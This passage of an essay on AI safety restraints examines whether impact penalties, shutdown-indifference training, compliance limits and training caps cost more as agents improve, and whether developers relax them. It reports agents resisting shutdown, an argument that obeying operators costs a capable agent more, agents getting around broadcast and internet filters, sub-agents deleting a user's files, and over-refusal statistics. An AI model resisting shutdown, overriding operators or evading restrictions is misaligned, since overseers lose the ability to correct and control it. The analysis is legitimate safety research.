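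Turner compared the formulas in a simple grid puzzle in which an agent can disable its off-switch on the way to a goal. With the original formula, the agent disabled the switch and finished the puzzle whenever λ was 1 or less. Above 1, the penalty for finishing the puzzle exceeds the reward, so the agent leaves the switch on only because it has no incentive to finish. With the rescaled formula, finishing carries no penalty, and the agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less.

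That is a clear improvement, but only on one tiny puzzle. Turner leaves open whether the rescaled penalty would lead to mild behaviour in richer environments. The safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could undermine the measurement by restricting its own future actions, and Turner largely agreed. Turner has since rejected the idea that a reward function specifies the goal a trained agent will pursue. If he is right, even a perfect formula wouldn't guarantee a restrained agent.

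Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that any impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the agent do useful work. A measure can easily meet the first two conditions by giving up the third. If every action carries a penalty slightly larger than any reward the agent could earn, the agent does nothing, so it carries out no catastrophic plan. Shah also gives the example of an asteroid about to wipe out humanity. An agent that avoids large impacts couldn't stop the asteroid, even if it knew everyone wanted it to.

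Turner replied that people's approval would help, because an action they dislike makes them more likely to switch the agent off, which changes what it can achieve and so raises the penalty. He added that nobody had yet found a goal that an agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way, and that it was too early to call the problem impossible after one person had worked on the method for two months. Shah answered that approval covers only some of what people want, and that the more the method depends on approval, the less independent it is of human values. Shah admits that he hasn't proved his claim. Turner's buffer criterion doesn't settle the disagreement either, since it assumes that some satisfactory plan has a much lower impact than any catastrophe.

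Shah's example suggests that an impact limit could hinder agents much more as they become more capable. The limit makes no difference to a weak agent that couldn't deflect an asteroid anyway, but it would stop a strong agent that might be able to. Few jobs are like this. A better agent probably has more low-impact ways to make the London booking. An impact limit is therefore most likely to become a greater hindrance where people want agents to make large changes to the world, such as building infrastructure or running a public health campaign.

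### Interruption

People who stop an agent lose whatever it would have produced during the pause. Training an agent to accept being stopped can reduce its output more, because it may make the agent less likely to persist with useful work.

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains why agents might resist shutdown. In the set-up described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), an agent can press its own off-switch, leave it alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans ahead and doesn't care about tampering with the switch for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects from running to what it expects from being off, and will press the switch if it prefers being off.

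How much an agent would give up to stay on depends on its patience. If it receives a reward of 1 per step and discounts each later step by a further factor of γ, running forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − γ). This is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the more patient agent would sacrifice up to ten times as much reward to avoid shutdown. An agent needs patience to do work that produces results only after weeks, so the patience that makes it useful for long tasks also gives it a stronger reason to resist shutdown.

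Thorstad doubts that this makes catastrophe likely. A request to stop is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues, so an agent that cares about the outcome has a reason to comply. It may also care about respecting people's wishes, which would give it a reason not to tamper with the switch. If so, willingness to stop might require little beyond ordinary good behaviour. But people want a reliable off-switch mainly in case the agent turns out not to care about the right things, and Thorstad's reply doesn't help much with such an agent.

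Obedience can also be expensive when the agent knows better than its operator. Suppose an operator orders an agent to stop 100 jobs. Stopping a sound job wastes $100 of work, and stopping a harmful one prevents $1,000 of damage. If 20 of the jobs are harmful, obeying prevents $20,000 of damage and wastes $8,000 of work. If a better agent makes fewer mistakes and only 5 of the jobs are harmful, obeying prevents $5,000 of damage and wastes $9,500 of work. An agent with better judgement than its operator therefore loses more by obeying, unless the damage from each harmful job also grows. This doesn't justify letting the agent choose which orders to follow, because an agent with a hidden flaw in its goals might be just as confident in its own judgement.

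Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, tested this with agents that collect coins on grids of up to 5 by 5 squares. Each grid has a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier runs, and earns

reward = 0.9^(a − (i − 1)/k) × coins collected ÷ most coins possible in a run of that length.

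Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose there are two lengths, and the agent chose the longer one in its first two runs. In the third run, a perfect long run earns 0.9 and a perfect short run earns about 1.11. Since the agent can't remember what it chose before, its best strategy is to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

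On new grids, the trained agents collected 74% of the coins available in the length they had chosen, compared with 64 to 67% for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing lengths at random kept the agents from fitting their training grids too closely. The training didn't slow learning on the grids, although it requires repeating each grid many times.

The measure behind this apparent benefit of restraint leaves out the main loss. It scores collecting 2 out of 2 coins the same as collecting 4 out of 4. On a grid where a short run offers 2 coins and a long run offers 4, an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while one that chooses at random averages 3, a loss of 25%. If the long run offers 100 coins, the random agent averages 51, a loss of 49%. Thorstad makes this objection and notes that the loss in coins has no upper bound. With two run lengths, the relative loss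 stays below half, but with ten it approaches 90% if almost all the value is in the longest. An agent that is indifferent to extra time therefore loses more as it becomes able to achieve more with that time.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies the method to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a typical training question, the model has to write a policy memo. It can keep the default shutdown time and score up to 7 out of 10, or ask for more time and score up to 10. On new questions like this, Qwen chose the longer option 99.5% of the time before training and 48.7% afterwards. If each choice earned the memo's maximum score, Qwen's average would fall from almost 10 to about 8.5. Llama chose the longer option only 79% of the time before training, and its average would fall by no more than 0.9. The average would therefore fall further for the model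 that was better at picking the highest score, but two models are far too few to establish a trend.

An agent loses less by not interfering with its shutdown when it would have to give something up to interfere. In one question, a speech for a mayor scores 4 if the agent shuts down early, which has a 60% chance, and 9 if it shuts down late, for an average of 6.0. The agent can raise the chance of a late shutdown from 40% to 70%, but the effort lowers each score by 1, so the average becomes 6.5. An agent that doesn't interfere therefore loses 0.5 points, or about 8%. On questions like this, training lowered the average probability of interfering from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. If every question had the same numbers as the mayor example, Qwen's average score would fall by only about 0.16 points.

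These are answers to multiple-choice questions, and neither model had to keep a real task running. Thornley argues that such agents would still be useful because they would behave like people who are certain they can't affect when they will die, and would make the best of whatever time they expect. If so, an agent wouldn't choose at random between long and short jobs when someone else sets the running time. OpenAI's rule that a person must renew an agent's time limit fits this well, since the agent then doesn't need to want more time. The loss Thorstad describes would then mainly affect agents that have to secure their own running time. For other agents, the people who approve extensions would take on the burden.

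### Whether agents keep to the limits

A limit doesn't reduce an agent's performance when the agent ignores it. Suppose an agent that always kept to a limit would complete 10 fewer tasks out of 100. An agent that keeps to it half the time would complete only about 5 fewer. If the measured loss falls from one generation to the next, agents may therefore have found better permitted plans, or they may be complying less often.

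Task difficulty can affect compliance. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 375 harmful and 60 harmless tasks in a simulated environment. All eight refused fewer of the harmful tasks when they had to choose their own tools than when the researchers supplied the right tool for each step. But refusals didn't fall steadily as tasks got longer, and some models refused more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues believe that these agents sometimes appeared to refuse a long task when they had actually failed to plan it. This apparent restraint would disappear as the agents became more capable.

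The harmless tasks give a rough measure of what the refusals cost. The table shows the results when the models chose their own tools.

| Smaller and larger model | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5 | 10% and 8% | 76% and 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 15% and 2% | 58% and 39% |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 19% and 0% | 16% and 74% |

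In each family, the larger model refused fewer harmless tasks, which supports the view that restraint interferes less with useful work as agents become more capable. Qwen provides the best evidence, because its larger model also refused many more of the harmful tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused fewer harmful tasks as well as fewer harmless ones, so it may just be more permissive, and GPT-5 refused only one fewer harmless task than GPT-5-Mini. Planning failures may explain some of the smaller models' refusals, since Qwen3-32B refused only 8% of the harmless tasks when the researchers supplied the tools.

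Making agents more compliant can take almost no effort. Thorstad describes an experiment in which the three most capable of 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95% of the time when not told to allow it. An instruction to allow it reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instruction clearer. Yang and colleagues couldn't switch off one of Codex's editing tools, so they told the agent not to use it. In the runs they checked, Codex used the tool 344 times when allowed to and four times when restricted to running code.

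Newer models may also comply more reliably. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), two recent Claude models always kept to their assigned work, while older models often did not. Kanchi cautions that this doesn't prove a trend across generations.

None of these experiments measures both compliance with a limit and the tasks lost because of it over several generations of the same model. Researchers could do this by giving every generation the same tasks under three conditions: no limit, an instruction to respect a limit, and software that makes the limit impossible to break. The tasks lost under the software would show the limit's full effect, and violations under the instruction would show how often each model complied. If a newer model lost more tasks than its predecessor under the software but fewer under the instruction, and broke the limit more often, its smaller loss under the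 instruction would come from breaking the limit.

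## Whether developers relax limits that have become costly

An agent doesn't need to break a limit that its developer has removed. If restraint sacrifices more usefulness as agents improve, and developers are unwilling to accept the loss, we should find cases where they relaxed a limit because it was holding back a better model. A relaxed limit isn't enough evidence by itself, because the developer may have found a better way to prevent the same harm or changed its mind about the danger.

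### Caps on answer length

The best-documented cases are the caps on answer length that developers use in reinforcement learning. Developers set these caps to save computation and keep training stable, not for safety, so raising one removes no protection. But the cases show how developers treat a limit once a model starts reaching it.

Agentica raised the token cap twice while training *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, the small model that Hou and colleagues later trained to write less. The cap started at 8,000 tokens and rose to 16,000 after 1,040 training steps and to 24,000 after 1,520. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 22.9% to 33% under the first cap and to 43% under the second. The figures for the third stage start at 38%, below where the second stage ended, so it isn't clear how much the last increase added.

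Luo, Tan and colleagues, who trained the model, started with a low cap to save money. They estimate that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of this size, with at least 32,000 tokens per answer, would take at least 70,000 hours on an A100 chip. They needed only 3,800 hours, or about $4,500, because they started from a model already trained on R1's answers and raised the cap in stages. The increases were part of the method, so the developers were postponing an expense rather than giving in to pressure.

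Other developers raised the cap when the model's answers approached it. The Chinese company MiniMax raised its cap from 40,000 tokens to 80,000 in five steps (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025). It decided when to take each step partly by checking whether the longest 1% of answers were nearing the cap. It raised the cap gradually to keep training stable.

In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral required answers to keep getting longer throughout training. It twice raised the length it allowed without a penalty, from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000. In tests on its smaller model, the average reward rose by about the same amount each time answers doubled in length, at least between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens. Longer answers took up more memory, so Mistral twice halved the size of its training batches.

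Mistral also gave the model harder problems as it improved. The model's answers grew longer and Mistral raised the limit, as people who expect restraint to become a greater disadvantage with more capable models would predict.

Few developers measure how much the old cap on answer length lowered accuracy, but *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports such a comparison. After the cap rose from 8,000 tokens to 16,000, a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 over 500 training steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 55% to 62%. Some of this may come from the extra training. But under the old cap the model had needed 1,000 to 2,000 steps just to recover the ability it lost at the start, so the change in cap was probably responsible for most of the difference.

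A tight cap can also make up for an early loss of accuracy by speeding up later improvement. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a first training stage capped at 8,000 tokens lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems from 48.4% to 44.6%. But that model then improved faster at 16,000 tokens than one that skipped the first stage, apparently because it had learned to be concise. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) likewise found that training in stages was more efficient at first and did not limit the model's later performance.

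Developers sometimes tighten caps again after raising them. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and doubled its cap every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. In the last stage of training, they brought back tight caps, sorting problems into three levels of difficulty and giving each level its own cap and instruction. Users can now choose the level.

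| Mode | Average tokens used | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 (a harder competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% | 52.5% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% | 78.4% |

On AIME, choosing the medium mode cuts token use by more than half and lowers the score by 0.6 points. On the harder competition, the score drops by 4.3 points. The high mode also scores about 2 points lower on each test than the best version from before this stage. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to training one model on three lengths at once, and they accepted the loss so that people with easy questions wouldn't have to pay for long answers. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to keep some token limits however capable the model is, but no comparable reason to limit an agent's access to a customer's files.

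### Penalties for moving away from the starting model

Developers have also dropped the anchor described earlier, which keeps a model close to the one it started from. In the projects below, they judged the anchor by its effect on learning and stability, and did not use it for safety. It looks more like a safety measure than a length cap does because it helps to preserve the model's original behaviour when developers train on human preferences.

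Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University left the anchor out of *DAPO* (2025), a widely shared method for reasoning training. They argued that a model learning to reason at length can end up far from its starting point, so it doesn't need to be held close. Mistral's reasons in *Magistral* were that its models moved a long way with or without the anchor, and that computing it meant maintaining an extra copy of the model. If Mistral is right, the anchor was hardly restraining the model, and its removal is little evidence of how developers treat limits that do.

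*DAPO* removed the anchor but kept a cap of 20,480 tokens on answers, with a penalty for those longer than 16,384. The researchers added their changes one at a time and judged each limit by whether the model did better with it. Loosening a limit on how far one update can raise the probability of a token took accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 36% to 38%, and adding the length penalty then raised it to 41%.

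*Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics chips. When the model began to produce nonsense, the developers tried the anchor, but the reward stopped rising. They removed the anchor and replaced it with another limit, a tight cap on the size of each training update, which stopped the nonsense while holding back the reward less.

When Tang and colleagues removed the anchor from a smaller version of their model, with 104 billion parameters, and put nothing in its place, training collapsed. They therefore kept the anchor in the first stage, but reset it to the latest version of the model every 400 steps. An anchor that moves like this limits how fast the model changes but not how far. They then retrained the original model on short, correct answers from the first stage, which gave them a stable starting point for the second. They removed the anchor in that stage because they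 thought it would now only hinder exploration.

Long training doesn't always lead developers to drop the anchor. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept it for a run of about 16,000 chip-hours on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and Agentica kept it for DeepScaleR. The strength of the penalty may partly explain the disagreement. *Scaling Up RL* and *Ring-Zero* set it at 0.0001, a tenth of the value that stopped progress in *Kevin*. Developers who find that a limit hinders training too much can often weaken it instead of removing it.

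### Teams that build coding agents

The people who build agents also decide how to restrain them. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents at 12 organisations. The interviews took place between February and May 2026 and lasted 60 to 75 minutes each. Fifteen of the interviewees work at large technology companies. The researchers then surveyed 80 other builders, 55 of whom they recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

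Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that teams were sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they knew the risks. One said that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". Lyu and colleagues don't report how many people described this, and their sample can't show whether it is typical. The interviews took place over only four months, so they also can't show whether teams became more reluctant as their agents improved. Still, this is the most direct evidence that concern about performance keeps safeguards out of real products.

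The accidents they described were serious. One agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a way around a restriction on broadcasting messages. Another started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. Perhaps because of such experiences, 80.8% of survey respondents who rated the idea thought it effective to enforce the most important limits through software, such as restricted access and sandboxes, instead of relying on instructions. Developers seem to value hard limits more than their own habits suggest.

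Human code review is a clearer case of a check that weakens as agents improve. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another described a growing backlog of unreviewed changes. Review became too slow for the amount of code the agents produced, and people accepted code they didn't understand because they had to keep moving. No one at these companies seems to have decided to abolish review.

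Teams also remove limits that no longer serve their purpose. When models were weaker, developers added fixed rules and fallback procedures to catch their mistakes. One interviewee said that these became "shackles" once the model grew stronger. Removing such a rule can look the same as relaxing a safeguard under pressure. The difference is whether the rule existed because the agent was incompetent or because it might do harm, and one rule can serve both purposes. For example, requiring an agent to ask before deleting files protects against both a clumsy agent and a skilled one with the wrong goal.

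### Decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Limits that companies place on themselves are a more direct test because their purpose is safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* report that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

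This is the strongest evidence that developers relax limits as those limits become more costly, because the new condition explicitly mentions competitors. But the pledge limited the company rather than its agents. The rewritten policy also relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which Anthropic may consider better protection. And a pledge to pause is unusually costly to keep, because nobody can say in advance how long the pause would last.

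Six months later, Anthropic accepted a pause anyway. In July it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. On 31 August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also paused work on its models several times after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, testing and operation that involved tools for its most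 capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope people had authorised.

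These decisions are evidence against the prediction that competition always leads developers to relax their limits. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up training time while competing for customers. However, almost all of the pauses followed an incident, when the benefit of a limit is as easy to see as its drawbacks. The record is therefore also consistent with a company relaxing its limits in years without incidents and tightening them after each one.

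Several of the pauses were also short, and safety wasn't the only reason for them. By September, OpenAI was facing a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack. An agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra even if it had cared only about sales. A permanent limit that customers dislike would be a harder test of restraint. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with safeguards that make it refuse advanced cybersecurity requests, but it already plans looser ones for users admitted to a special programme. That might be a sensible way to apply the limit only to the people who need it, or it might be the first step towards dropping it.

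None of these decisions came with a figure for the work or revenue the company expected to lose, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic dropped its pledge because keeping it would have meant losing more, because it thought the pledge did less good than before, or because its rivals had made no similar promise. The public record is also uneven, because a company will probably announce a pause that makes it look responsible but may never disclose that it raised an agent's spending cap or widened its permissions.

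### How large a cost a market allows

Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax may be prohibitive in a competitive market. If two companies have equally capable models and one model costs 10% more to run because of its safety training, customers will gradually move to the other. Switching takes little work when programs reach both models over the internet.

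Leike's example is the image generator DALL·E 2, which OpenAI launched with cautious safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and became more widely used. Leike points out that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways.

The 10% figure is a judgement that depends on the companies being evenly matched. If the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a company that is 10% more expensive is only two to three weeks behind its rival, about the length of OpenAI's August pause. A company with a lead of several months could accept a much larger tax, which may be why Anthropic's new policy puts so much emphasis on having a lead. A company without a lead would need its rivals to accept the same limit, which Leike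 thinks enforced common standards would make possible.

Competition matters less for agents that do alignment research inside the company, and Leike thinks a tenfold or even a hundredfold cost might be acceptable there. Suppose this research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000% would raise it to 11%, which a company could still afford. This works only if the next model's tax isn't much higher than the current one's. If the tax rises with each generation, the costs compound, and restraining agents eventually becomes too expensive even for work that faces no competition.
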